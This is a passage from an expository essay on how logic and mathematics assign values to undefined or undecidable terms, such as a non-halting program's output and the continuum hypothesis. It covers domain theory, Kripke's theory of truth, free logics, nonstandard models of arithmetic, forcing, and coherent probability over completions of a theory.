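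The term h is the ordinary number 0, which the program "print 0" outputs. The term c is also a 0-or-1 indicator, and its definition doesn't involve ⊥. A program that searched ZFC for a proof or refutation of CH would denote ⊥, but c is defined by whether CH is true, regardless of whether ZFC proves it.

### Parallel-or and the strong Kleene tables

Logical operations can also be strict or non-strict. The statement "2 + 2 = 4 or Z halts" is true whatever Z does, so we may want it to evaluate to true even if we check the second half by running Z. In 1952 Kleene published what are now called the strong Kleene truth tables, which give a result whenever the known inputs are enough to determine it.

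| p or q | q = true | q = false | q = ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = true | true | true | true |
| p = false | true | false | ⊥ |
| p = ⊥ | true | ⊥ | ⊥ |

| p and q | q = true | q = false | q = ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = true | true | false | ⊥ |
| p = false | false | false | false |
| p = ⊥ | ⊥ | false | ⊥ |

"Not" exchanges true and false and leaves ⊥ unchanged. All three operations are monotone. "p or not p" is therefore ⊥ when p is ⊥, so a law that always holds in ordinary logic sometimes has no truth value here.

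Most programming languages evaluate "p or q" from left to right. They return true for "true or ⊥", but never finish evaluating "⊥ or true". To follow Kleene's table, a program must alternate between running the two sides and stop when either returns true. This operation is called parallel-or. In 1969 Scott was unsure whether to count it as computable, because it differs from ordinary step-by-step calculation: "It seems harmless, but maybe we should think about it more."

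Plotkin showed that parallel-or is not definable in PCF. A PCF function of two truth values must evaluate one of them first, unless it ignores both, and if that one is ⊥, it never reaches the other. He used this to construct two PCF expressions that each test a function on the inputs (true, ⊥), (⊥, true) and (false, false). If the function gives the same results as parallel-or, one expression returns 0 and the other returns 1. Otherwise, neither returns anything. No PCF function passes all three tests, so the two expressions behave identically in every PCF program, although domain theory assigns them different denotations. Adding a parallel conditional to PCF removes the mismatch.

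Parallel-or is still computable in the usual sense, because any computer can alternate between two tasks. PCF lacks it only because of its design, whereas the function t is not computable in any language.

Plotkin also considered an operation ∃ that takes a test f and returns true if f(n) is true for some natural number n, false if f returns false without looking at its argument, and ⊥ otherwise. With this operation and the parallel conditional, PCF can define everything in its domains that is computable. Suppose f(n) checks whether proof number n derives a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, every f(n) is false, but ∃(f) is still ⊥, because no finite part of the search rules out a later contradiction.

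### Bounds that keep improving

A partial result about a real number, such as that π lies between 3.14 and 3.15, can be much more informative than ⊥. Pattinson and Mohammadian (2021) describe how domain theory represents a real number by a nested sequence of intervals. For π, the intervals [3, 4], [3.1, 3.2], [3.14, 3.15] and so on shrink to the point π. A narrower interval contains more information, so it is higher in the information order. This structure is called the interval domain, and Blanck, in *Interval Domains and Computable Sequences*, attributes it to Scott.

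Running programs to approximate Ω gives intervals that shrink from only one side. Before any program has halted, we know only that Ω is in [0, 1]. If the program 0 halts, the lower bound rises by 1/2 and the interval becomes [1/2, 1]. If 110 then halts, it becomes [5/8, 1]. The lower bounds approach Ω, but the upper bound stays at 1, so the limit is the interval [Ω, 1] and not a single number. (If we generate the program by tossing a coin, the remaining 1 − Ω is the probability that the computation yields ⊥.)

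We could lower the upper bound by proving that certain programs run forever. But no program can bring the upper bound down to Ω in the limit, because that would make Ω computable.

If we track only lower bounds, r means "at least r", and we can order numbers by r ⊑ s whenever r ≤ s. In this order, Ω and h are each the limit of a rising chain that a program can produce. For h, the program starts with the lower bound 0, runs Z, and raises the bound to 1 if Z halts. Z never halts, so the bound stays at 0, which is the correct value of h.

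This is consistent with the proof that no program converts z into h. In the new order, 0 ⊑ 1, so a function that takes ⊥ to 0 and 1 to 1 is monotone. An output of 0 is now a provisional lower bound instead of a final answer, so someone who reads it after a billion steps still does not know whether it will later change to 1.

### Kripke's theory of truth

The philosopher Saul Kripke used a similar construction to define truth for sentences that contain the word "true". Stern (2024), in *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, writes that it is still one of the most prominent approaches after almost 50 years. Alfred Tarski's older approach uses a hierarchy of languages, each with a truth predicate that applies only to sentences of the languages below it.

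Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) gives an example that does not fit such a hierarchy. Suppose John Dean says that all of Richard Nixon's statements about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that all of Dean's are false. Each statement is about the other, so neither can be on a higher level. Yet if Dean has also said something true about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false, and we can then evaluate Dean's.

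Kripke starts with a language in which "true" is undefined for every sentence. Sentences without the word, such as "snow is white", already have truth values. At the next stage, "true" applies to the sentences that are already true and does not apply to those that are already false. This gives "'snow is white' is true" a truth value, and the process then repeats. The strong Kleene tables determine the values of compound sentences. "Every sentence of a certain kind is true" becomes false as soon as one such sentence is false, and true once all of them are true.

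At each stage, some sentences are true, some are false and the rest have no truth value yet. Each stage is therefore a function from sentences to {true, false, ⊥}, where ⊥ means "no truth value yet", and moving to the next stage is a monotone operation on such functions. A sentence that has received a truth value therefore never loses or changes it. Eventually the process reaches a stage after which no new sentences receive truth values, and this stage is the least fixed point.

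The finite stages 0, 1, 2, ... are not enough to reach the fixed point. Let S₀ be "snow is white", and let each Sₙ₊₁ be "Sₙ is true". Each sentence becomes true one stage after the previous one. "All of these sentences are true" therefore becomes true only after all the finite stages, and the statement that it is true takes another stage. Kripke's rule for "all" takes infinitely many sentences into account at once, so his operation, though monotone, is not continuous, and the limit of the finite stages need not be a fixed point. He continues the process through the infinite ordinals, which number the stages beyond all the finite ones.

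Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value at the least fixed point. "This sentence is true" is ungrounded, but it is true at some other fixed points and false at others, just as any number solves x = x. "This sentence is false" corresponds to x = not x, whose only solution is ⊥, so it has no truth value at any fixed point. Kripke calls such sentences paradoxical.

In Kripke's theory, "Z halts" has a truth value from the start because it does not contain the word "true", and that value is false. A sentence lacks a truth value because of how sentences refer to one another's truth, and the length of a search makes no difference. Kripke also denies that "undefined" is a third truth value. He holds that a sentence without a truth value fails to express a proposition, and that rules for handling such sentences don't change logic, just as conventions about terms that designate no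 number don't change arithmetic.

### Logics in which a term may have no value

We can also reason about z without giving it any value, even an artificial one. This requires changing standard logic, which assumes that every term names something. It includes t = t as an axiom for every term t, and lets us infer from any statement about t that the statement is true of something. We could therefore infer from "z = z" that some number equals z, and hence that Z halts.

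The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* describes logics that allow this inference only for terms that exist or are defined. In the logic of partial terms, which Michael Beeson and Solomon Feferman used for constructive mathematics, t↓ means that t has a value. We must establish t↓ before we can infer from a statement about t that something satisfies it. Stärk's *Why the constant undefined* contrasts this approach with the computer science practice of adding ⊥ to the possible values.

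Free logics differ in how they treat simple statements that contain a term without a value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Negative free logic makes all of them false, positive free logic allows some to be true, and neutral free logic gives them no truth value. The logic of partial terms follows the negative convention, so "z = z" is equivalent to z↓, which means that Z halts. Since Z never halts, "z = z" is false, but ZF cannot refute it. Such logics usually have a second relation, t ≃ s, which holds if t and s have the same value or neither has one. We can prove "z ≃ z" without knowing anything about Z.

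Scott developed a related logic in the 1970s in which a free variable may stand for something undefined. In Beeson's version, a variable always stands for something that exists. *Definedness* (Feferman, 1995) surveys these logics and their use in proving that programs terminate.

Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, finds it unnatural for "x = x" to fail, and observes that free logics have not caught on among users of proof assistants (programs for writing and checking formal proofs). One reason he suggests is that users of a free logic must deal with definedness in every proof, even though it is seldom an issue. This is less of a drawback for terms such as z, where the main question is whether a value exists.

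### Default values

Many proof assistants give every term an ordinary value. In Lean and Isabelle/HOL, 1/0 = 0. This does not lead to a contradiction, because "/" is defined as ordinary division when the denominator is not 0 and as 0 when it is. Any theorem that does not mention division is unaffected. Paulson notes that some laws become simpler, such as (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z, which needs no exception for z = 0. Others still need one, such as x/x = 1, which fails for x = 0.

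Systems differ in how they treat division by 0. Mulligan (2015), in *Adventures in Formalization 4*, reports that the proof assistant Agda accepts a division only with a proof that the denominator is not 0. In the same mailing-list discussion, Mario describes a system in which 1/0 is the empty set. If we treated z as Agda treats division, we could not write the term without a proof that Z halts.

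A value can also be fixed but unspecified. For example, Paulson defines a natural number α as "the natural number less than 0". Nothing fits this description, so α could be any natural number, but we can still prove that α = α and α < α + 1. All descriptions that nothing fits get the same value, so α also equals "the smallest even prime greater than 2". On this approach, z would equal the output of loop, and even someone who knew that Z never halts could not tell whether z = 1.

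The approaches treat z as follows.

| Approach | What z denotes | "z = z" |
|---|---|---|
| Domain theory, with equality as a mathematical relation | ⊥ | True |
| Domain theory, with equality as a test that a program runs | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Logic of partial terms and negative free logic | Nothing | False |
| Positive free logic | Nothing | True |
| Neutral free logic | Nothing | No truth value |
| Unspecified value | Some number | True |
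| Default value 0 | 0 | True |

If the default is 0, then z is 1 if Z halts and 0 otherwise, which is the definition of h. Lean accepts such a definition even though no general procedure could carry it out. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its mathematical library freely uses the axiom of choice, and with it the principle that every statement is either true or false. For division, a program can check whether the denominator is the integer 0 and, if so, return the default. For z, it would have to detect that Z never halts and then return 0, which means computing the function t, and no program can do that.

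Wayne defends 1/0 = 0 as consistent but warns that a default that is good for a theorem prover may not be good for a programming language. Defaults can also be a problem for someone reading a theorem. If non-terminating programs had the value 0, a reader of "z = 0" could not tell whether the program returned 0 or never returned anything. Paulson describes a remedy for limits, where one states that a sequence converges to a number instead of writing that its limit equals the number. The corresponding statement here is "Z halts with output 1", which is false under every convention.

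Choosing a default also doesn't settle whether Z halts. If the default is 0, "z = 0" is equivalent to "Z never halts", and ZF proves neither statement. If the default is 1, ZF proves that z = 1 without proving whether Z halts, since Z can return only 1 if it halts and we have stipulated 1 if it doesn't.

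## Values in nonstandard models

A convention such as 1/0 = 0 assigns a value to a term. We can also look for a value of z in a mathematical structure where Z halts. Such structures exist and satisfy every axiom of ZF, but they contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2, ..., and the number of steps Z takes to halt there is one of these extra numbers.

### Models and the completeness theorem

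A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with an interpretation of the theory's basic symbols (such as 0, S, + and × for PA), in which all the theory's axioms are true. The standard model of PA is the natural numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication. In a model of ZF, a relation between the objects plays the role of "is a member of".

The rules of proof never lead from truths to a falsehood, so whatever a theory proves is true in all its models. Gödel's completeness theorem, from his 1929 doctoral thesis, is the converse, that a theory proves every statement that is true in all its models. Equivalently, every consistent theory has a model. A statement is therefore independent of a theory exactly when it is true in some of the theory's models and false in others.

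Leon Henkin later proved the theorem by building a model out of the language itself. For every property the language can express, he added a name for an object that has the property if anything does. He then went through all statements in order, adding each one as an axiom if it was consistent with the axioms so far, and its negation if not. The objects of the model are the names, and two names stand for the same object if the final theory proves them equal. A program cannot in general carry out this construction, because it would have to decide at each step whether a theory is consistent.

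### Numbers beyond every ordinary number

To obtain a nonstandard model of PA, add a new name k and the infinitely many axioms k > 0, k > 1, k > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough ordinary number k makes any finitely many of them true. The extended theory is therefore consistent and has a model, in which k is larger than every ordinary number. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) gives this argument and shows that PA has as many countable nonstandard models as there are real numbers. (A countable model is one whose elements we can number 0, 1, 2, ....)

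The ordinary numbers are the smallest elements of such a model. The model also contains k + 1, 2k and k², as well as k − 1, k − 2 and so on without end, because PA proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor. This infinite descent is consistent with induction. Induction implies that any non-empty set of numbers defined by a formula has a smallest member, but no formula of arithmetic defines the set of nonstandard numbers.

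### A model in which Z halts

If ZF is consistent, so is ZF with the added axiom "Z halts". By the completeness theorem, this theory has a model M, which contains a number t such that Z halts at step t.

The number t is nonstandard because, for every ordinary number n, ZF proves that Z is still running after n steps, so this is also true in M. *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension* (2022) points out that we can speak of running a program inside a nonstandard model even for a nonstandard number of steps. In M, a run of t steps is a sequence of states of length t, each of which follows from the one before by the rules of Z.

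In M, Z returns 1 because it reaches a "proof" of a contradiction that nobody could write down. PA proves the consistency of each finite part of its own axioms, a fact that Hamkins (2018) uses in *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm*. ZF also proves the consistency of each finite part of its own axioms. The contradiction in M must therefore use an "axiom" at a nonstandard position in the list of axioms, and the real list has no such entry.

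| | Standard model | M |
|---|---|---|
| Z after any ordinary number of steps | Still running | Still running |
| "Z halts" | False | True |
| h | 0 | 1 |
| z | None | 1 |
| BB(215) | An ordinary number | A nonstandard number |
| Output of loop | None | None |

BB(215) is nonstandard in M because the 215-state machine that searches for contradictions in ZF halts there, and BB(215) is at least as large as that machine's halting time.

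### Models can add halts but not remove them

PA proves every true halting claim, so a program that really halts after n steps does so, with the same output, in every model of PA. If PA proves that a program never halts, it halts in no model. The models disagree only about programs that run forever without PA being able to prove it. (This is another way to see why an independent claim of non-halting is true.)

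Hamkins also studies end extensions, which add new numbers to a model above all the existing ones. A program that halts in a model also halts in every end extension, because the extension still contains the record of its run. But every model in which PA is consistent has an end extension in which PA is inconsistent. So a program that searches for contradictions in PA can run forever in a model and halt in an end extension of it. As the model is extended, the program's halting indicator can rise from 0 to 1 but never fall back, like the provisional lower bounds of domain theory.

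### Tennenbaum's theorem

A program cannot find the values of terms by building a nonstandard model of PA and looking them up, because Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no countable nonstandard model of PA is computable. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) calls a model computable if we can code its elements as ordinary numbers so that programs carry out its arithmetic on the codes. The standard model is computable in this sense. Maia (2026), in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem*, gives the stronger form that neither addition nor multiplication is computable in any nonstandard model.

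For addition, the proof uses a number a that stores information no program can compute. Number all programs, and let pᵢ be the ith prime. Let n be a nonstandard number in the model, and let a be the product of the primes pᵢ, with i below n, for which program i outputs 0 within n steps given input i. PA proves that this product exists for every n.

1. Let i be an ordinary number. If program i really outputs 0 on input i, then pᵢ divides a. If it really outputs 1, then pᵢ does not divide a, because PA proves that the output is 1.
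2. Suppose a program could add in the model. To test whether pᵢ divides a, it could try each element b in turn, add together pᵢ copies of b, and check whether adding 0, 1, ... or pᵢ − 1 to the sum gives a. PA proves that division with remainder always works, so the search ends, and pᵢ divides a exactly when the remainder is 0.
3. We could then write a program q that outputs 1 on input i if pᵢ divides a, and 0 if it does not. Let j be the number of q. If q outputs 1 on input j, then by step 1 pⱼ does not divide a, so q should have output 0. If q outputs 0, then pⱼ divides a, so q should have output 1.

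So no program can compute addition in M. We know that h is 1 in M only because we chose M to make "Z halts" true.

Tennenbaum's theorem depends on which operations we take as basic. In *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, Pakhomov (2022) constructed a theory with different basic symbols that is definitionally equivalent to PA, which roughly means that each theory can define the other's symbols and then proves the same theorems. This theory has a computable nonstandard model. The same technique gives a theory definitionally equivalent to ZF that has a computable model. The addition and multiplication defined in Pakhomov's nonstandard model still form a nonstandard model of PA, so by Tennenbaum's theorem neither is computable. Pakhomov also proved that the technique fails for true arithmetic, the theory of all statements true in the standard model.

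### The universal algorithm

Z can return only 1, so z is 1 in every model in which Z halts. Some other programs that never halt have different outputs in different models. W. Hugh Woodin found an extreme example, a program that prints nothing in the standard model but can print any finite sequence of numbers in a suitable nonstandard one. Hamkins gives a simplified proof and notes that Volodya Shavrukov independently made essentially the same argument in a 2012 email.

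The program, e, prints numbers in batches. At the first stage, it searches for a PA proof that, for some sequence s, "e does not print s at this stage as its last batch". If it finds one, it prints s and moves on to the next stage, where it searches for another proof of this kind. Each new proof must use a shorter initial part of PA's list of axioms than any earlier stage did. This length cannot keep falling forever, so PA proves that e prints only finitely many numbers.

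In the standard model, e prints nothing. If it printed anything, there would be a last successful stage, at which e printed some sequence s because PA proved that e does not print s at that stage and then nothing more. But e did exactly that, so PA would have proved a false statement, which is impossible because PA's axioms are true in the standard model.

It follows that for every finite sequence s, PA does not prove "e does not print s at the first stage and then nothing more". If it did, e would find a proof and print something. The negation is therefore consistent with PA, so by the completeness theorem PA has a model in which e prints exactly s.

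Hamkins further proves that if e prints s in some model, and t is any longer sequence in that model that begins with s, then the model has an end extension in which e prints exactly t. He also proves that for every infinite sequence of natural numbers, there is a model in which the output of e begins with that sequence. The output counts as finite in that model, but its length is a nonstandard number. The infinite sequence could be the digits of Turing's diagonal number, which no program prints in the standard model.

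Let u be the first number that e prints. Like z, u has no value in the standard model, but for every natural number there is a model in which u equals that number. So there is no single value that u "would have had" if e had printed something. In nonstandard models, a non-terminating program can have any output consistent with the axioms, and the axioms prove almost nothing about u.

Stronger axioms do not solve the problem, because Woodin's theorem applies to every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list. For example, Rasmus Blanck and Ali Enayat have a version of e that prints something in exactly those models where PA is inconsistent. Adding "PA is consistent" as an axiom would leave no models in which it prints anything, but the new theory would have a universal algorithm of its own. *The universal finite set* (2017) extends the result to set theory, with a definition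 that gives the empty set in many models of ZFC but any desired set in suitable others.

### Changing the continuum hypothesis without changing arithmetic

M gives h a different value than the standard model does because M has extra numbers. Two models of ZFC can give c different values even if they have exactly the same numbers.

Gödel's constructible universe gives a model in which CH is true. Cohen's method, called forcing, enlarges a model instead. Hamkins (2011), in *The set-theoretic multiverse*, describes how it works when we begin with a countable model V of ZFC. Let ℵ₁ be the next infinite size after that of the natural numbers, and ℵ₂ the one after that. In ZFC, CH is equivalent to the statement that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers. To make it false, we add ℵ₂ new ones:

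1. A condition is a finite amount of information about the new numbers, such as "the fifth digit of new number 12 is 1".
2. A requirement is something that we can always meet by adding to a condition. For example, we can always make new numbers 12 and 13 different by choosing different digits for them at a position that the condition has not yet mentioned.
3. Since V is countable, we can list all the requirements in V and extend a condition step by step to meet each of them. The complete information that results, G, is not in V.
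4. The new model V[G] contains everything that we can build from G and the sets in V. All the axioms of ZFC are true in it.

Cohen also had to show that ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ remain different sizes in V[G]. V[G] therefore has more than ℵ₁ real numbers, so c is 0. To make c equal to 1, we use conditions that are countable pieces of a list of real numbers. G is then a list of length ℵ₁ that contains every real number, and the construction adds no new real numbers that the list could miss. *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012) compares CH to a light switch, because we can turn it on and off by moving to larger and larger models.

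Forcing adds no natural numbers, so the same arithmetic statements are true in V and V[G], including those about which programs halt. Since we can also start from a model in which Z halts, all four combinations of values for h and c occur in models of ZFC.

Z halts only in models with extra numbers, so the standard model gives a reason to prefer one answer for h. It cannot settle c this way, because models with the same numbers give different answers for c.

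### One universe of sets

Gödel, who believed in a single universe of sets, argued in 1947 that CH is a question about how many points are on a line, and that analysing "how many" gives the question a definite meaning. Two sets have the same size if some function matches their members one to one, and such a function either exists or does not. Scientific American (2013) quotes his conclusion that the independence of CH shows only that "these axioms do not contain a complete description of reality".

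Someone who holds this view needs a way to find better axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Woodin's case against CH. He looked for theories that settle every question about a certain part of the universe of sets in a way that forcing cannot change. If certain large cardinals exist and an unproved conjecture is true, there are such theories for a part large enough to decide CH, and all of them imply that CH is false. The strongest, which comes from an axiom called (∗), implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers.

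But there is a parallel case for CH. Assuming large cardinals, adding CH to ZFC settles all statements of the same logical form as CH, again in a way that forcing cannot change, and CH is essentially the only statement of that form that does this. According to Scientific American, the rival candidates for new axioms include forcing axioms, which imply that CH is false, and "V = ultimate L", which implies that it is true. *Generalized Continuum Hypothesis* reports that Woodin came to believe that CH is true because of his work on ultimate L, and that a proof in May 2021 strengthened the opposite case by deriving (∗) from a forcing axiom.

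A question can have an answer even when experts disagree about it, and Woodin's change of mind makes most sense if he thinks CH has one. But disagreement makes the answer harder to find by Gödel's method. Donald Martin, who believed CH was meaningful, conceded in 1976 that the sceptics' "case will continue to grow stronger" until a new axiom decides CH.

### A multiverse of sets

Hamkins argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that these universes are all real. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is true in some and false in others. He considers the question settled, because set theorists know in detail how to make CH true or false and what else can be true alongside it. He also argues that no new axiom could decide CH in the way Gödel hoped, because set theorists have worked extensively in both kinds of universe and would not accept an axiom that implied one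 kind was illusory.

Defenders of a single universe reply that V contains all sets, so there is nothing outside it from which to build V[G]. The construction above started from a countable model, which is only a small part of the universe. Hamkins compares this reply to the claim that −1 has no square root, which is true of the real numbers but false in a larger number system that mathematicians came to accept. He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. We can represent complex numbers exactly as pairs of real numbers, but no construction inside V gives an exact copy of V[G].

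Woodin raised a different objection to a narrower view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the generic multiverse. This multiverse contains only the universes we can reach from a starting universe by forcing or undoing forcing, and a statement is true if it is true in all of them. On this view, CH is neither true nor false, but h is 0 everywhere if it is 0 at the start. Woodin showed that if the Ω Conjecture holds, a program could work out a broad class of truths about the whole multiverse from the truths about one small part of each universe. This conflicts with the idea that the universe of sets is too rich for any such part to describe. The encyclopedia concludes that the most promising reply is to accept that some statements have truth values even though forcing can change them. Pluralists must then explain why CH is not one of these statements.

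### Feferman's view that the question is indefinite

Feferman, who believed in neither a single universe of sets nor many, argues in *Is the Continuum Hypothesis a Definite Mathematical Problem?* (2011) that mathematics is about structures that people conceive of more or less clearly. In his view, only a completely clear conception gives every statement a truth value. He thinks our conception of the sequence of natural numbers is clear enough, but not that of the collection of all subsets of an infinite set. Allowing only subsets definable in some specified way, as in Gödel's constructible universe, would make this collection precise, but it would also change the question, because CH is about arbitrary subsets.

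In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, Feferman (1997) compares set theory to a story. Some things are true in *Hamlet* and others are false, but the play leaves open many questions that no research on it could answer. He adds that mathematical stories are less arbitrary than fiction.

In his 2011 lecture, Feferman also imagined a committee deciding whether to add CH to the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The committee learns that even large cardinal axioms do not settle CH, and loses interest. He admitted that this does not show that CH is indefinite. A committee might also lose interest in whether a large cardinal axiom is consistent, but that is a question of arithmetic and therefore definite on his view.

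Feferman also proposed a formal test. Classical logic proves "φ or not φ" for every statement φ, but intuitionistic logic does not. The test uses classical logic only for collections that we regard as definite and intuitionistic logic elsewhere, and it counts φ as definite if the resulting theory proves "φ or not φ". Feferman conjectured that CH fails this test in a theory that assumes the set of all real numbers exists but does not assume the same of the set of all sets of real numbers. Rathjen proved the conjecture in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (2014).

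The result depends on which collections are sets in the theory. If we add the axiom that the subsets of any set form a set, the theory does prove "CH or not CH", as Feferman noted. Rathjen's theorem therefore shows that doubts about the collection of all sets of real numbers lead to doubts about CH. It gives someone who already accepts that collection no reason to doubt it, and Rathjen leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about CH.

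### Whether the standard model is definite

Feferman's view of h depends on the natural numbers being a definite structure, but axioms of the kind used in PA cannot single them out. Even if we took every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, we could still add the name k as before and get a nonstandard model.

Richard Dedekind excluded nonstandard models by requiring induction for all sets of numbers, including those that no formula defines. In a nonstandard model, induction fails for the set of ordinary numbers, which contains 0 and the successor of each of its members but leaves out k. Any two structures that satisfy Dedekind's axioms are exact copies of each other. However, Feferman finds the notion of "all sets of numbers" unclear. He thinks we understand the sequence of tallies I, II, III, ... before we have any axioms. Ferreira, in *Categoricity and Mathematical Knowledge*, similarly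 argues that we can properly formulate notions such as number only informally.

We could also use Tennenbaum's theorem to define the standard model as the only countable model of PA with computable addition and multiplication, but this definition helps only someone who already knows which numbers are ordinary. A computation must finish after finitely many steps, and "finitely many" means an ordinary number of them.

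On Hamkins's multiverse view, no universe has the true natural numbers. *The Copernican Multiverse of Sets* (2020) discusses one of the multiverse axioms, Well-foundedness Mirage. In its strong form, the axiom implies that the natural numbers of every universe contain nonstandard elements when seen from some other universe. Victoria Gitman and Hamkins showed that the axioms are consistent if ZFC is. They did this by constructing a multiverse from certain countable models of ZFC, including some in which Z halts.

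The positions therefore differ about h as well as c.

| View | h | c |
|---|---|---|
| One universe of sets | 0 | 0 or 1, but we do not know which |
| Generic multiverse | 0 | Differs between universes |
| Hamkins's multiverse | Differs between universes | Differs between universes |
| Feferman | 0 | No definite value |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for multiverses that include models in which PA is inconsistent. To show that such models exist, we must assume that PA is consistent. According to the theory in which we make the argument, these models are therefore wrong about a halting question. A pluralist can reply that this background theory is only one option among many. But the same question then arises about whatever theory the pluralist uses to describe the options, so the view becomes a "moving target".

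Doubts about the natural numbers also extend to proofs, since a proof is a finite sequence of formulas. M contains an object that is, in M, a ZF proof of 0 = 1. If the numbers in M were as legitimate as any others, this proof would be legitimate too. It would then no longer be a plain fact that ZF is consistent or that CH is independent of ZFC.

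## Spreading probability over the completions of a theory

The values of h and c differ between models of ZFC, but someone who has to act may still want to say how likely each value is. One way is to divide a total probability of 1 among the completions of ZFC. A completion of a theory is a consistent extension that proves or disproves every statement in the theory's language, so each completion of ZFC gives h and c definite values.

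### Coherent credences

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define when credences fit a theory T. An assignment P of credences to statements is coherent if it meets these requirements:

- If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Other familiar laws follow. For example, P(φ) and P(not φ) add up to 1, and if T proves that φ implies ψ, then P(φ) is at most P(ψ).

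Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that coherent credences amount to a probability distribution over the completions of T. Given such a distribution, P(φ) is the total probability of the completions that contain φ. Every completion contains all the theorems of T, and none contains two statements that T proves incompatible, so P is coherent.

The other direction starts by listing all statements as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and deciding in order whether each is true. A completion is an infinite path through a tree that branches at every statement. P determines how much probability each branch gets: P(φ₁) goes to "φ₁ is true" and the rest to "φ₁ is false", then P(φ₁ and φ₂) goes to the branch where both are true, and so on. These amounts determine a unique distribution over infinite paths, just as the probabilities of finite sequences of coin tosses do for infinite sequences. Inconsistent paths get no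 probability, because a proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many statements, and the probability of the path is already 0 by the time it reaches the last of them. In 1966 Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended the approach to languages with infinitely long statements.

### What coherence requires of h and c

With ZFC as the theory, coherence requires the following credences.

| Statement | Coherent credence |
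|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 |
| The googolth digit of π is d | 1 for the correct d, 0 for the others |
| Z is still running after n steps | 1 for every ordinary number n |
| h is 0 or 1 | 1 |
| h = 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| c = 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |

All four combinations of values for h and c occur in models of ZFC, so we can give them any four credences that add up to 1. The credence that Z returns 1 equals the credence that h = 1, and the remaining credence goes to completions in which z has no value.

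Beliefs about other statements limit the choice. ZFC proves that if there is an inaccessible cardinal, Z never halts. Someone who is 90% confident that there is an inaccessible cardinal can therefore be at most 10% confident that Z halts. Someone who becomes certain that ZFC is consistent must rule out every completion in which Z halts. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) describes the same kind of update for PA.

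### Demski's procedure

Coherence links credences to one another without saying where to start. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, defines particular credences by building a completion at random:

1. Draw a random statement, using a method that favours short ones but gives every statement some chance.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with the statements kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
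3. Repeat forever.

The credence in φ is the probability that the procedure eventually keeps φ. Demski starts with no axioms, but we can also start with those of a theory such as ZFC.

Every statement turns up repeatedly, so the procedure eventually keeps either φ or its negation. It never keeps both, because they contradict each other. The result is therefore, with probability 1, a completion, and the credences are coherent.

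For a small example, let H be "Z halts" and K be "there is an inaccessible cardinal", and suppose we draw only from H, K, ¬H and ¬K. Following Jeremy Hahn's description of the procedure, we make the chance of drawing a statement proportional to 2^−length. H and K have length 1 and their negations have length 2, so the chances are 1/3 each for H and K and 1/6 for each negation. ZFC proves that H and K are not both true, and we assume that the other three combinations are consistent with it.

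| First statement kept | Chance | What the procedure keeps next |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1/3 | ¬K, because H rules out K |
| K | 1/3 | ¬H, because K rules out H |
| ¬H | 1/6 | K with chance 2/3, ¬K with chance 1/3 |
| ¬K | 1/6 | H with chance 2/3, ¬H with chance 1/3 |

The credence in H is 1/3 + 1/6 × 2/3 = 4/9. The credence in K is also 4/9, and the remaining 1/9 is the credence that both are false. If we drew only from H and ¬H, the credence in H would be 2/3. It is lower here because drawing K first rules out H.

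These numbers depend heavily on notation. If the language had a one-symbol statement for "Z never halts" and expressed "Z halts" as its negation, the same calculation would give "Z halts" a credence of only 2/9, even though Z itself would be unchanged. Since ZFC neither proves nor refutes H, no proof in ZFC will ever correct the difference.

### Why no program computes coherent credences

No program can carry out step 2, because no program can decide in general whether statements are consistent. But Demski shows how to approximate the credences. In round t, a program draws statements one at a time and spends time t looking for a contradiction after each draw. If it finds one, it removes the latest statement. The round ends when φ or its negation turns up, and the estimate of P(φ) is essentially the fraction of rounds that end with φ.

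Every contradiction takes finite time to find, so undetected contradictions become rarer and the estimate converges to P(φ). In the example, about 2/3 of the rounds end with H until t is large enough for the program to find the proof that H and K conflict. After that, the proportion is 4/9. In general, the program can't check whether it has found all the relevant proofs, so it can't compute how close its estimate is to P(φ).

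Other coherent credences have the same problem. Suppose P is coherent with PA and a program can calculate any credence to any desired accuracy. We can then write a program q that estimates P("q outputs 1") to within 1/4 and outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

- If q outputs 1, PA proves this by verifying the run, so P("q outputs 1") is 1. The estimate is then at least 3/4, and q should have output 0.
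- If q outputs 0, PA proves that q does not output 1, so P("q outputs 1") is 0. The estimate is then at most 1/4, and q should have output 1.

So no such program exists for PA, and the argument also works for ZF. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), we must therefore choose between an uncomputable distribution and an inconsistent one.

### Gaifman's condition

A coherent reasoner can have a credence of 4/9 that Z halts and still be certain, for every ordinary number n, that Z is still running after n steps. Watching Z run for a trillion steps would not reduce the 4/9, because the reasoner was already certain that Z would still be running. The 4/9 is the credence given to completions that are true only in nonstandard models, where Z halts after a number of steps larger than every ordinary number.

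Gaifman's condition excludes such credences. It requires that

P(for all n, φ(n)) = the limit of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)) as n grows.

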